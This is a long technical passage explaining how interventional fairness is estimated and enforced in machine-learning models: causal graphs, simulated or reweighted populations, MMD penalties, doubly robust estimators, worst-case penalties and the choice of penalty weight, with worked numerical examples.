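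Simulating a person's features requires generating causes before their effects. Undirected edges make a complete ordering impossible, so Zuo and colleagues use an algorithm from Perković that orders blocks of variables instead. Variables connected by undirected edges go into the same block. The algorithm finds a block with no arrows leading to any other block, puts it last, removes it from the graph and repeats with what remains.

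The school data give 25 blocks, of which 23 contain a single variable. One of the others contains the mother's job and both parents' education, because the data do not settle all the directions among them. In the credit data, income, home ownership and length of employment form a block. There is no need to know what causes what inside a block, because one can model its variables jointly. The distribution of all the features under an intervention is then a product over the blocks that do not contain A:

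p(x | do(A=a)) = ∏ p(block | its direct causes), with A=a wherever A is a cause

The factor for A itself is missing because the intervention overrides whatever normally determines A.

The next step is to fit each factor to the observed data. For synthetic data, Zuo and colleagues use conditional normal distributions, which amount to linear regressions with normally distributed noise. For the school and credit data, they use contingency tables for discrete variables and mixture density networks for continuous ones. A contingency table records how often each value occurs for each combination of causes. A mixture density network takes the values of the causes and outputs the centres, widths and weights of several bell curves, whose sum can approximate a lopsided distribution or one with several peaks.

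The simulation goes through the blocks in order. In the earlier example, Z affects both A and the score, X = A + Z + U, so the order is Z, A, X. To simulate a person under do(A=1), we draw Z as 0 or 1 with equal probability, set A to 1 whatever Z is, and draw X from its fitted distribution for those values of Z and A. Repeating this with A=0 gives a second set of people, whose scores are 1 lower on average. This is the correct interventional gap, whereas the observed gap is 1.6.

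The simulation also intervenes on admissible attributes, fixing them at chosen values. In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues set each admissible attribute to its average. Interventional fairness requires equal distributions at every value of these attributes, so a penalty computed at one value could miss unfairness at another. Zuo and colleagues suggest averaging the penalty over several values.

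The last step is to run both sets of simulated people through the network and compute the squared MMD between the two sets of predictions. The simulated features do not depend on the network's parameters θ, so one can simulate the people once, before training, and recompute only their predictions when θ changes. Zuo and colleagues simulate 1,000 people per intervention for the synthetic data, 395 for the school data and 4,539 for the credit data. They keep a fifth of these simulated people for validation, which can show whether the network has equalised its predictions only for the people it was trained on.

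### When splitting the data is enough

For the school and credit data, the simulation was not strictly necessary. In both graphs nothing causes the sensitive attribute A, and Zuo and colleagues use no admissible attributes there. Under these assumptions, intervening on A gives the same distribution as observing it, so the real girls in the school data are a sample from the population under do(sex = female). Zuo and colleagues rely on this when they test their models by dividing the real test pupils by sex, and they could have done the same in training.

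Simulation did give larger samples, since the credit data include only 1,126 people aged 30, compared with the 4,539 simulated. But simulated people add no information beyond the records and assumptions used to fit the distributions, and a poor fit adds an error that the real groups do not have. Simulation has a clearer advantage if A has causes, as in the example with Z, or if there are admissible attributes to hold fixed, because splitting the data can then give the wrong distributions.

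### When the graph determines the distribution

An interventional distribution is identified if the graph and the distribution of the observed data determine it uniquely. Zuo and colleagues prove that the distribution of Ŷ is identified if and only if no undirected edge joins an intervened variable to one that is not intervened on. Undirected edges among the features that are not intervened on do not prevent identification, because the simulation draws those features jointly. An undirected edge between A and an admissible attribute does not prevent it either, because the intervention sets both. If every feature other than A is admissible, no simulation is needed, and the prediction is h(x,a).

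Perković's general condition is less strict. An undirected edge at an intervened variable prevents identification only if it could start a causal path to the outcome. Zuo and colleagues draw an arrow from every feature to Ŷ, so in their graphs every undirected edge between A and another feature could start such a path.

If nothing causes A, every edge at A points outwards and the problem disappears, at least when there are no admissible attributes. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022) prove that each of the other features is then either definitely affected by A or definitely not. They consider the assumption reasonable for most sensitive attributes. Religion is a possible exception because it may depend on where someone comes from, but then place of origin should arguably count as a sensitive attribute too.

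Without that assumption, the direction of an undirected edge can change whether a model is judged fair. In the example with Z, suppose we know that A and Z both affect X, but not whether Z affects A or A affects Z. Both graphs fit the data perfectly. If Z affects A, intervening on A does not change Z. If A affects Z, the intervention also changes Z, and the whole observed gap of 1.6 is an effect of A.

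Zuo and colleagues deal with such cases by listing every possible way to direct the edges in question, computing the unfairness for each, and penalising the average. The table shows the squared MMD (γ = 1) for the predictor Ŷ = X + vA:

| Weight on A | If Z affects A | If A affects Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0.140 | 0.360 | 0.250 |
| v = −1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| v = −1.3 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
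| v = −1.6 | 0.053 | 0.0003 | 0.027 |

The predictor with v = −1.3 has the lowest average, but it is not exactly fair under either graph. It may be a sensible hedge if we have no idea which graph is right. However, the average weights every graph equally, which nothing in the data justifies. Someone who was 90% sure that Z affects A would do better with v close to −1.

Averaging also takes more work as the number of undirected edges at A grows, because each combination of directions may need its own fitted distributions and simulated people. The four unidentified graphs that Zuo and colleagues test have 2, 4, 2 and 9 valid combinations. The methods in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) and in Chikahara's paper penalise the worst case instead of the average.

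Leaving the problem untreated can make models trained with a fairness penalty less fair than models trained without one. Chikahara ran the public code from Zuo and colleagues on synthetic data with 45 densely connected variables. The trained models had an average unfairness of 0.302, compared with 0.061 without a fairness penalty. Chikahara attributes the higher unfairness to undirected edges at the sensitive attribute.

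### How far the measured MMD can be from the true one

Even when the graph identifies the distribution, the simulated people only approximate the people an intervention would produce. Let P₀ and P₁ be the true distributions of the predictions under the two interventions, and let F₀ and F₁ be the distributions that the simulation would give with unlimited draws. MMD is a distance, so the direct route from P₀ to P₁ cannot be longer than the detour through F₀ and F₁. The same holds with the roles of P and F exchanged, and together these facts give

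|MMD(F₀,F₁) − MMD(P₀,P₁)| ≤ MMD(F₀,P₀) + MMD(F₁,P₁)

The bound applies to MMD, not its square. Even if training brings the simulated MMD to zero, the true MMD can still be as large as the right-hand side of the bound.

#### Too few simulated people

A finite simulation adds another distance on each side, between the simulated sample and the distribution it comes from. For standard normal predictions and γ = 1, this distance is typically about 0.037 with the 316 simulated pupils per intervention in the school training data, and it falls to 0.002 with 100,000. This error is the easiest to reduce, because simulating more people takes only computing time.

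#### Badly fitted distributions

In the example without Z, where X = A + U, suppose the fitted model underestimates the effect of A and simulates scores from X = 0.9A + U. With w = 1, the penalty reaches zero at v = −0.9. The simulated predictions are then standard normal under both interventions, but the true predictions under do(A=1) have a mean of 0.1. With γ = 1, the true MMD is 0.044, exactly equal to the bound. An error of 0.1 in the effect of A is ordinary in small datasets. With 158 people in each group, the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.11.

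In other cases the bound is larger than the actual error. If the fitted model makes every score 0.3 too high under both interventions, the two errors cancel and the measured MMD for this predictor is correct, although the bound allows an error of up to 0.26.

The network changes during training, so a bound that holds for any network is useful. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD(F₀,P₀) is at most twice the largest difference between the simulated and true probabilities of any event involving people's features under do(A=0). This follows from the earlier bound on MMD in terms of event probabilities, because a deterministic network's predictions depend only on the features and A. The same holds for do(A=1). When the fitted effect is 0.9 instead of 1, the largest difference is 0.04, so the measured MMD is off by at most 0.08, however the network uses the score.

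Some fitting methods remove the differences that MMD is supposed to detect. The usual conditional normal distribution, for example, has the same variance for all values of the causes. Suppose that the true scores follow N(0,1) under do(A=0) and N(0,4) under do(A=1). A fit to two equally large groups gives both a variance of 2.5. If the model's prediction is the score itself, the simulated MMD is 0, while the true MMD is 0.31. A characteristic kernel cannot help, because the difference is absent from the simulated data.

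Contingency tables and mixture density networks are more flexible, but they need more data. A table for a feature with three causes, each with five possible values, has 125 rows, so the 316 pupils in the training data would average 2.5 per row. Flexible methods can also produce people who could not exist. One feature in the credit data is the loan as a percentage of income. The simulation draws this percentage from a distribution fitted to income, loan amount and two other features instead of calculating it, so it may not match the simulated person's loan and income.

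Nobody knows P₀ and P₁, so the bound cannot be calculated directly. But if nothing causes A, one can compare simulated people with real people who have the same value of A. Zuo and colleagues plot this comparison. Their plots for the school data cover boys' schools, addresses, internet access and travel times, and the simulated values look similar to the real ones. However, according to their causal graph, sex affects none of these features. It affects only study time, how often pupils go out, and how much they drink on weekdays and at weekends. A good fit matters most for those four features, because only their distributions differ between the two interventions. The plots for the credit data are more informative because they show the loan as a percentage of income, which age does affect according to the causal graph.

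#### A wrong graph

A wrong graph can cause a larger error than either of these. Suppose Z affects A, but the graph has the arrow reversed. A penalty based on this graph favours v = −1.6 over v = −1, as the table shows. The simulated squared MMD is then 0.0003, but the true value is 0.053. Without squaring, the true MMD is 0.23, about five times the error from the poorly estimated effect. More data will not reveal the mistake, because both graphs fit the data equally well.

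With limited data, algorithms also make mistakes about arrows that unlimited data would settle. Chikahara points out that learning a graph over many variables requires many statistical tests, whose errors accumulate. A missing arrow between A and a feature is particularly harmful. If no other route connects them, the simulation gives the feature the same distribution under both interventions, so the penalty does not measure any unfairness that passes through that feature.

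### Hidden common causes

The procedure assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones. Zuo and colleagues assume this because the algorithms that learn the graph have difficulty without it, and Chikahara assumes it too.

Suppose nobody had recorded Z in our example, so the data contained only A and X. Because a test score cannot change someone's sex or race, we would draw an arrow from A to X and attribute the whole observed gap of 1.6 to A. The penalty would again favour v = −1.6, which overcorrects by 0.6. This time, comparing simulated with real people would not reveal the mistake, which is to treat the observed groups as if an intervention had produced them. The simulated scores for A=1 would match the real ones perfectly.

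If there may be hidden common causes, data can determine at most a less informative kind of graph, a partial ancestral graph. Perković notes that Jaber and colleagues published an algorithm in 2019 that decides whether an interventional distribution can be identified from such a graph. Zuo and colleagues leave extending their method to hidden causes for future work.

They also assume that there is no selection bias, so the way people entered the dataset does not distort the relationships among their features. This is doubtful for the credit data, which describe people who received loans. If a lender approved young applicants only when they had a high income, age and income would be related differently among borrowers than among applicants. The simulation would treat that relationship as an effect of age, and the trained model would correct for it when it scored new applicants.

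## Can the interventional distributions be compared without simulating them?

Simulated people are only as realistic as the distributions fitted to generate them. We can instead reweight the real people. If a variable Z affects both A and the other features, the people observed with A=1 have a different mix of Z from the whole population. We can correct this by giving more weight to those whose value of Z is underrepresented in that group.

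### Weighting real people

Inverse probability weighting weights each person by one over the probability of their value of A, given the adjustment set. In the common-cause example from the first section, A=1 for 80% of people with Z=1 and 20% of people with Z=0, and the score is X = A + Z + U. Someone with A=1 gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if Z=1 and 1/0.2 = 5 if Z=0. Of every 100 people with A=1, 80 have Z=1 and 20 have Z=0, so each group has a total weight of 100. Weighting lowers the average score from 1.8 to 1.5 for people with A=1 and raises it from 0.2 to 0.5 for people with A=0. The gap between the averages falls from 1.6 to 1, which is the interventional gap.

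The same weights correct the whole distribution. With n people in the data, the weighted mean embedding for A=a is

μ̂_a = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢφ(ŷᵢ)

where wᵢ is 1/P(A=a | zᵢ) if person i has A=a, and 0 otherwise. The squared distance between μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ estimates the squared MMD. For the predictor Ŷ = X with γ = 1, weighting lowers the squared MMD from 0.360 to the correct interventional value of 0.140 in a large sample.

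The weighting method needs a model of the propensity score, P(A=a | Z), but no model of the other features. People with A=1 and a given Z already have the scores they would have under do(A=1). The data therefore retain differences in spread that a badly fitted simulation would smooth away. Chikahara fits the propensity score with a small neural network before training the predictor, and the weights stay the same when the predictor changes.

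The adjustment set must not include anything that A affects. If we weighted by the probability of A given both Z and X, the scores would have the same distribution in both groups, and the unfair predictor Ŷ = X would have an MMD of zero. The direct causes of A are a safe choice if there are no admissible attributes and no hidden common causes. With admissible attributes, the weight for do(A=a), do(X_ad=x) is one over the probability of having both values, and anyone without both values gets a weight of zero.

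### When some people have almost no chance of a value

Suppose A=1 for 99% of people with Z=1 but only 1% of people with Z=0. A sample of 100 people with A=1 then contains about one person with Z=0, whose weight of 100 equals the combined weight of all the others. In 37% of such samples, no one has Z=0, so the weighted average describes only people with Z=1.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how much the weighting reduces precision. In the original example, 100 people with A=1 give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted people. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, they give about as much as 4. Admissible attributes make the problem worse by dividing the data further. In one of Chikahara's synthetic experiments, the sensitive attribute and the admissible attribute each consist of three yes-or-no variables. The 4,000 training examples are therefore split among 64 combinations,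 or about 62 per combination.

In a finite sample, the raw weights for each value of A do not average exactly 1, so the mean embeddings have the wrong length. One remedy is to self-normalise, which means dividing the weights for each value of A by their average. If the average weight is 1.1 for A=1 and 0.9 for A=0, a model that gives everybody the same prediction has an estimated squared MMD of (1.1 − 0.9)² = 0.04 with a Gaussian kernel. Self-normalising makes the estimate zero, the correct value. Chikahara self-normalises in all experiments.

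Another remedy is clipping, which caps the largest weights. If we cap the weights in the original example at 2.5 and then self-normalise, 100 people give an effective sample size of about 90 instead of 64. But people with Z=1 now make up two thirds of the weighted group with A=1 and one third of the group with A=0. The estimated gap is 1.33, between the interventional gap of 1 and the observed gap of 1.6, so a penalty based on it would overcorrect. Chikahara tried clipping at the 95th, 97.5th and 99th percentiles of the weights, found little effect on accuracy or fairness, and so left it out of the main experiments.

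Neither remedy helps if a combination never occurs. The second example college of Salimi and colleagues admits people on qualifications alone, so it is interventionally fair. But no unqualified man applies to department A, and all ten men who apply there are admitted. Self-normalised weighting would therefore estimate that everyone would get in if we made all applicants men and sent them to department A. The correct figure is one half, which is also what weighting gives for women, so a fair college would appear to have a gap of 50 percentage points. Evaluating the admission rule directly on unqualified men would avoid the error, because the rule is known even for kinds of applicant missing from the data.

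### Kernel methods for treatment effects

Weighted mean embeddings come from research on the effects of treatments such as drugs. Here the sensitive attribute replaces the treatment, and the prediction replaces the outcome. *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (Muandet, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2018) defines the kernel treatment effect as the MMD between the distributions of outcomes a population would have with and without the treatment. This measure can detect the effect of a drug that raises high blood pressure and lowers low blood pressure while leaving the average unchanged.

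They prove that if the propensity scores are known and bounded away from 0 and 1, the error of a weighted embedding shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as for an ordinary sample. Their printed formula divides by the number of treated people, but the estimate is unbiased only if it divides by the total number of people, as in the formula above.

Muandet and colleagues also separate the effect of a treatment from differences between the people who receive it. In our example, the effect accounts for 1 of the observed gap and the differences for 0.6. Separating them requires the distribution of scores that people with A=1 would have had with A=0. They estimate it with an outcome model instead of weights. They learn from the untreated group how the mean embedding depends on the covariates (Z in our example), then average it over the covariates of the treated group. Without approximation, the computation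 takes time proportional to n³.

#### Doubly robust estimators

An estimator that relies on one fitted model is wrong if that model is wrong. Doubly robust estimators combine both kinds. Let m(a,z) be the outcome model's mean embedding of the predictions for people with A=a and Z=z. The doubly robust estimate is

μ̂_a = (1/n) Σᵢ [m(a,zᵢ) + wᵢ(φ(ŷᵢ) − m(a,zᵢ))]

The first term is the outcome model's prediction, and the second corrects it using weighted data. The estimate converges to the truth if either the outcome model or the propensity score is correct. Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes*, write the bias as the average product of two errors, one in the propensity score and one in the outcome model.

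We can check this on the average score under do(A=1), whose true value is 1.5. Suppose we estimate the probabilities of A=1 as 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and the effect of Z in the outcome model as 0.9 instead of 1. Self-normalised weighting then gives 1.63, the outcome model gives 1.45, and the doubly robust estimate is 1.507.

*Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings* (Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton, 2025) compares how fast the two approaches' errors shrink as the sample size n grows. Under its assumptions, the error of an outcome model alone shrinks at best as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes at least 16 times as much data. The doubly robust error can shrink as n^(−1/2), which lowers that to four times as much. The paper also covers any rule that assigns values with given probabilities, not only setting everyone to one value.

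Much of this work tests whether a treatment affects the distribution of outcomes. An ordinary permutation test does not work because shuffling A also destroys its relation to Z. *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) proposes a modified shuffling, while the test in *An Efficient Doubly-Robust Test for the Kernel Treatment Effect* (Martinez-Taboada, Ramdas and Kennedy, 2023) requires no shuffling. *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (2026) and *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) extend doubly robust embeddings to subgroups with particular features.

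Leman and colleagues handle images, text and graphs by training a deep kernel to maximise the test's estimated power. They mix in a fixed characteristic kernel with a minimum weight, so the combined kernel stays characteristic even if the neural network discards information. They then split fresh data into halves, estimate the difference in mean embeddings on each, and take the inner product of the two estimates. If the treatment has no effect, this inner product divided by its standard error is approximately standard normal. In their experiments, the test detected effects much more often than tests with a fixed kernel or a tuned bandwidth. An auditor could use the test to check whether a sensitive attribute affects the images or text that a model produces.

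Double robustness is less convenient in a training penalty because the outcome model describes the trained model's own predictions and would have to be refitted as θ changes. Propensity weights can be computed once, and Chikahara uses only these. All of these methods also need an adjustment set, and choosing one requires knowledge of the causal graph.

### A graph over clusters of variables

Errors accumulate when learning a large graph, so Chikahara groups the variables into clusters and learns a graph over the clusters, using an algorithm by Anand and colleagues. In census data on income, for example, marital status and family relationship form one cluster, and education and native country form another. An arrow from one cluster to another means that some variable in the first affects some variable in the second. Using 15 clusters in place of 45 variables requires far fewer statistical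 tests, which leaves fewer chances for error.

The user has to choose clusters whose arrows do not form a cycle. Clusters can form a cycle even if the underlying graph has none, for example if one variable in cluster C affects a variable in cluster D, while another variable in D affects another in C. Chikahara tested partitions with such cycles on synthetic data, and the method lost much of its advantage but remained comparable with its competitors.

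A cluster graph also leaves out information needed to choose an adjustment set. Suppose talent and coaching both have arrows into a cluster of school results. If both affect the same grade, they become related among pupils with equal results. If talent affects only the maths grade and coaching only the sports grade, and the two grades are otherwise unconnected, talent and coaching remain unrelated. The cluster graph has the same arrows in both cases. Anand and colleagues therefore add marks to the graph that record which clusters become related or unrelated when others are held fixed.

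### Several candidate adjustment sets

If the graph showed every cluster that directly causes A, Chikahara could usually adjust for those clusters. But the direction of some edges at A may be unknown, and each way of directing them gives a different set of causes. In our example, if we do not know whether Z affects A or A affects Z, the candidate sets are {Z} and the empty set. The weights for {Z} are those calculated above. With the empty set, everyone with the same A has the same weight, and the method compares the observed groups.

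Chikahara rules out impossible combinations of directions, lists the remaining candidates and uses the marks to check whether each one needs extra clusters. If the marks are not enough to tell, the algorithm splits some clusters into single variables and learns the graph again. If the learned cluster graph is correct, at least one candidate is then a valid adjustment set for the true graph. Some of the densely connected synthetic datasets had 64 candidates.

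The penalty is the largest unfairness over the candidates. An exact maximum has an awkward gradient, because it depends only on the worst candidate and jumps when another becomes the worst. Chikahara replaces it with a smooth version called Mellowmax. For M candidates with unfairness g₁, …, g_M, this is

(1/ω) log[(1/M) Σₘ exp(ωgₘ)]

Its gradient is a weighted average of the candidates' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(ωgₘ). As ω increases, it moves from near the average to near the maximum.

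How large ω must be for the smooth maximum to approximate the exact maximum depends on the scale of the penalty. The predictor Ŷ = X − 1.3A has a squared MMD of 0.013 if Z affects A and 0.018 if A affects Z. With Chikahara's setting of ω = 10, these values would give the two candidates weights of 49% and 51%, so the smooth maximum would behave like an average. But Chikahara's formula makes both values about 32 times larger with 128 random features, which changes the weights to 19% and 81%. Changing ω to 2 or 100 made little difference in the experiments, but an exact maximum gave consistently less accurate predictions.

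### Comparing many groups at once

A sensitive attribute with N values has N interventional distributions, and comparing all of them in pairs takes a number of comparisons that grows as N². Chikahara avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, or barycenter. Let μ₁, …, μ_N be the mean embeddings and μ̄ their average. Multiplying out the squared distances over all ordered pairs gives

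Σₐ Σ_b ‖μₐ − μ_b‖² = 2N Σₐ ‖μₐ‖² − 2N²‖μ̄‖²

because the inner products ⟨μₐ, μ_b⟩ add up to ‖Σₐ μₐ‖² = N²‖μ̄‖². The squared distances to the average are

Σₐ ‖μₐ − μ̄‖² = Σₐ ‖μₐ‖² − N‖μ̄‖²

The sum of the squared MMDs over all ordered pairs of N distributions is exactly 2N times the sum of the squared distances from their embeddings to the average embedding. For example, suppose that three embeddings are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The squared distances between pairs are 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 12 when each pair is counted in both orders. The average is 1, and the squared distances to it are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. Multiplying that by 2N, which is 6, also gives 12. The identity holds only for squared MMDs. Without squaring, the ordered pairs add up to 8, while six times the sum of the distances to the average is still 12.

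Chikahara puts the computation for direct pairwise comparison at N²n² for each candidate adjustment set and each value of the admissible attributes. The barycenter reduces N² to N, and D random Fourier features reduce n² to nD. With N = 8 values of the sensitive attribute, n = 4,000 people and D = 128 features, this is a 250-fold reduction. Most of it comes from the random features, because once we have the 8 mean feature vectors, comparing all 28 pairs takes little computation relative to calculating about half a million cosines. The barycenter matters more if N is very large, for instance when the sensitive attribute combines sex, race, nationality and exact age.

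The barycenter gives every value of A equal weight, however few people have it. This protects small groups, but their embeddings are the noisiest.

### Comparing mean effects instead of distributions

Li, Liu and colleagues, in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, also penalise the worst case over candidate adjustment sets, but they do not use MMD. Their graph has one node per variable, which makes the candidates easier to find. Without background knowledge, a set of A's undirected neighbours can all be its causes only if every two of them are connected, because two unconnected causes would leave a pattern in the data that determines the direction of their edges to A.

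For each candidate set, they estimate the probability e that a person has A=1 and compute

AŶ/e − (1−A)Ŷ/(1−e)

The average of this quantity over everyone equals the effect of A on the mean prediction if the adjustment set is right. A second model, trained to predict the quantity from each person's features, gives an estimated effect for that person. The penalty is the average amount by which these estimated effects exceed a tolerance C in either direction, for the worst candidate. Training alternates between updating the effect models and updating the predictor.

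The method compares means, so it cannot detect a difference in spread, such as scores that follow N(0,1) under one intervention and N(0,4) under the other, if the means are equal for every kind of person. It can, however, detect unfairness that cancels out over the population. If predictions followed the coin example of Fawkes and Evans, half of each group would get a yes and the MMD would be zero. But the effect of A would be +1 for people with one value of the background factor and −1 for the rest, and an effect model that uses this factor would detect this.

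The effect model can also give misleading results if its inputs include features that A affects. Take the fair predictor Ŷ = X − A from the first worked example, and suppose half of the people have A=1. Among people with X = 0.5, the prediction is −0.5 for those with A=1 and 0.5 for those with A=0. The formula gives −1 for all of them, so the penalty treats the predictor as unfair. Comparing people with equal scores would make sense if the score were admissible, but here it is not.

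### Worst case or average?

Zuo and colleagues penalise the average over possible graphs, while Chikahara and Li and colleagues penalise the worst case. Both approaches agree on which predictors are perfectly fair, since an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. They differ when training trades some fairness for accuracy. With 64 candidate graphs, the average squared MMD could be 0.001 even if one graph has a value of 0.064 and the rest have zero.

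Suppose that nine graphs are possible, and that Z affects A in eight of them and A affects Z in one. The table shows which predictor of the form Ŷ = X + vA minimises each penalty, ignoring accuracy, and the squared MMD it leaves (γ = 1):

| Penalty | Best v | If Z affects A | If A affects Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.07 | 0.0007 | 0.051 |
| Worst case | −1.32 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

If the nine graphs are equally likely, the average is the better choice. But the eight graphs may differ only in arrows unrelated to the predictions, in which case their number is not evidence about Z. The worst case does not depend on how many graphs agree, and it protects people whichever graph is right. However, one implausible graph can determine the result, so it is worth using background knowledge to rule such graphs out.

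The worst case is also more sensitive to noise than an average, which reduces the noise in the individual estimates. If 64 estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the largest error would average about 2.3 standard deviations above zero. The real errors are not independent, because the estimates come from the same people, but the maximum is still more likely to come from a candidate with extreme weights and a noisy estimate.

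The protection also depends on whether the true adjustment set is among the candidates, because a penalty on the worst candidate gives no guarantee about a graph that the algorithm failed to consider. In Li and colleagues' tests on synthetic data without background knowledge, their algorithm found adjustment sets with an average precision of 0.44 and recall of 0.27, so it missed most of the correct sets. When they supplied the directions of half of the true graph's arrows, precision rose to 0.74 and recall to 0.40.

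## How is a model trained with an MMD penalty?

We can estimate the squared MMD between a model's predictions under two interventions by simulating people or by weighting real ones. To train a fairer model, we add this estimate to the prediction loss and minimise the sum:

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + λ · MMD²

The loss ℓ measures how wrong each of the N predictions is, for example by its squared error. The penalty weight λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

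### One training step

Training adjusts the parameters θ in many small steps, each based on a random batch of data. With simulated people, one step looks like this:

```
1. Draw a batch of real people with features x, attribute a, outcome y.
2. Draw m people simulated under do(A=0) and n under do(A=1).
3. loss = average of ℓ(y, h(x, a)) over the real people
4. s = h(x, 0) for each person simulated under do(A=0)
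   t = h(x, 1) for each person simulated under do(A=1)
5. penalty = average of k(s_i, s_j) over pairs with i ≠ j
           + average of k(t_i, t_j) over pairs with i ≠ j
           − 2 × average of k(s_i, t_j) over all pairs
6. θ = θ − step size × gradient of (loss + λ × penalty)
```

For demographic parity, s and t are the predictions for real people in the two observed groups. Chikahara also uses predictions for real people, but weights the averages to imitate an intervention.

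### How the penalty moves predictions

The derivative of the Gaussian kernel is

∂k(s,s′)/∂s = −((s − s′)/γ²) · k(s,s′)

Differentiating the penalty with respect to a single prediction sᵢ therefore gives

(2/(mγ²)) · [averageⱼ (sᵢ − tⱼ)k(sᵢ,tⱼ) − averageⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ − sⱼ)k(sᵢ,sⱼ)]

Training moves sᵢ against this gradient. The first average pulls sᵢ towards the other group's predictions, and the second pushes it away from the other predictions in its own group. When the two groups' predictions have the same distribution, these effects cancel on average.

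Both forces are strongest between predictions one bandwidth apart. They fall to 16% of that strength at a tenth of a bandwidth and to 5% at three bandwidths.

Suppose the predictions are 0 and 1 in the first group and 1 and 2 in the second, with γ = 1. The penalty moves the first group's 1 up, but it moves the 0 slightly down, away from the second group, because the push from the first group's 1 is stronger than the pull from the second group's predictions. This can happen because the penalty matches the groups' distributions, not individual predictions.

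### Why the penalty uses the squared MMD

A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. The noise is acceptable if the errors cancel over many batches, which requires the estimate to be unbiased.

The unbiased estimator from the section on estimation averages to the true squared MMD for every θ. Its gradient also averages to the true gradient if we can swap the order of averaging and differentiating. The textbook conditions for this swap fail for many neural networks, because units that switch on at zero put kinks in the function. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018), which uses MMD to train image generators, proves that the swap is still valid for almost all parameter values. Rychener and colleagues prove a similar result for a fairness objective that combines prediction loss with a squared MMD.

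The unsquared MMD has no unbiased estimator at all. Bińkowski and colleagues prove this with a mixture. Let P draw from a distribution P₀ with probability 1 − α and from P₁ with probability α, and let Q draw from each half of the time. Then

MMD(P,Q) = |α − ½| · MMD(P₀,P₁)

This has a sharp corner at α = ½. But the average of any estimate based on m predictions from P is a polynomial in α of degree at most m, and polynomials have no corners, so no such estimate is unbiased. The squared MMD is proportional to (α − ½)², a polynomial of degree 2, so two predictions from each distribution are enough for an unbiased estimate.

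Bińkowski and colleagues also prove that an estimate has unbiased gradients only if its own bias is the same for every θ. Gradients of the unsquared MMD are therefore biased too, and the same argument applies to the Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances.

#### What the biased estimator does in training

In the biased estimator, each prediction's similarity to itself is always 1, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. But the estimator divides the force that pushes predictions in the same group apart by m, the number of predictions in the group, instead of m − 1. With 10 predictions per group, this force is 10% too weak, so predictions bunch together.

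The fair predictor from the first worked example is Ŷ = w(X − A) = wU. If the true outcome is U, the most accurate weight is w = 1. The predictor is fair for every w, so a fairness penalty should not change this weight. But with λ = 10, γ = 1 and 10 predictions per group, training with the biased estimator shrinks w to 0.46. With 100 predictions per group, w is 0.96.

### Penalty or constraint?

A penalty trades accuracy against fairness at a fixed rate. With a constraint, training instead looks for the most accurate model within a set limit, such as a squared MMD of at most 0.01. The title of the paper by Zuo and colleagues calls their method a constrained optimisation approach, but they minimise a penalised loss.

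The value of λ does not tell us how unfair the trained model will be. In the first worked example, let the true outcome be Y = U + A, so that the real gap is one point, and let half of the people have A=1. The predictor is Ŷ = X + vA, and training chooses v to minimise the squared error plus the penalty. The table shows the remaining gap between the average predictions under the two interventions:

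| Penalty weight | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| λ = 10 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| λ = 100 | 0.13 | 0.025 | 0.34 |

With λ = 10, the penalty removes 79% of the gap at one bandwidth and 16% at another. The choice of λ also depends on the units. If a school converts its grades from a 20-point to a 100-point scale and widens γ to match, the MMD stays the same but the squared error grows 25-fold, so λ has to grow 25-fold to keep the same balance.

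No finite λ closes the gap completely in this example, because the squared penalty is almost flat near zero. A penalty on the unsquared MMD would close it for any λ above about 2.3 (with γ = 1), if one could compute its gradient exactly.

#### Searching for λ

Most researchers train a model for each of many values of λ and look at the resulting trade-offs. Rychener and colleagues try 25 values between 0.00001 and 10 in their classification experiments, and warn that a model's performance can be highly sensitive to λ.

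Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, choose λ and the bandwidth with a statistical test. They split the validation data into five parts, compute the MMD on each, discard any setting whose average differs significantly from zero, and keep the most accurate of the remaining models. The test can discard perfectly fair models because it uses the biased estimator, and it can pass unfair ones if the five values vary a lot.

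#### Adjusting λ during training

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. One of their objections is that penalties weaken accountability. Raising a regulator's limit on unfairness is a visible decision, whereas lowering λ has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

They recommend methods that aim for the limit directly. The simplest updates λ after each training step:

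λ ← max(0, λ + r · (MMD² − ε))

Here ε is the limit and r is a step size. The weight rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model is below it. In an experiment that required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%, this method met this requirement for a wide range of step sizes, but no fixed weight in the same range did.

The update needs an unbiased estimate. With the biased estimator and 20 predictions per group, even a perfectly fair model's estimate could average above a limit of 0.01, and λ would keep rising until the predictions bunched together enough to reduce the bias.

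#### Levels of unfairness that no λ can reach

If the loss and the penalty are both convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the parameters, every limit on the penalty corresponds to some value of λ. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition. Rychener and colleagues point out that even with a linear predictor, the squared MMD is a sum of convex and concave parts.

This can make some models unachievable at any λ. Suppose the real gap in the last example is 10 points instead of 1, with γ = 1. For λ below about 41, the best predictor has a gap of almost 10, and for any larger λ, its gap is at most 0.64. No value of λ makes training settle at a gap of 5, although a constraint could require exactly that.

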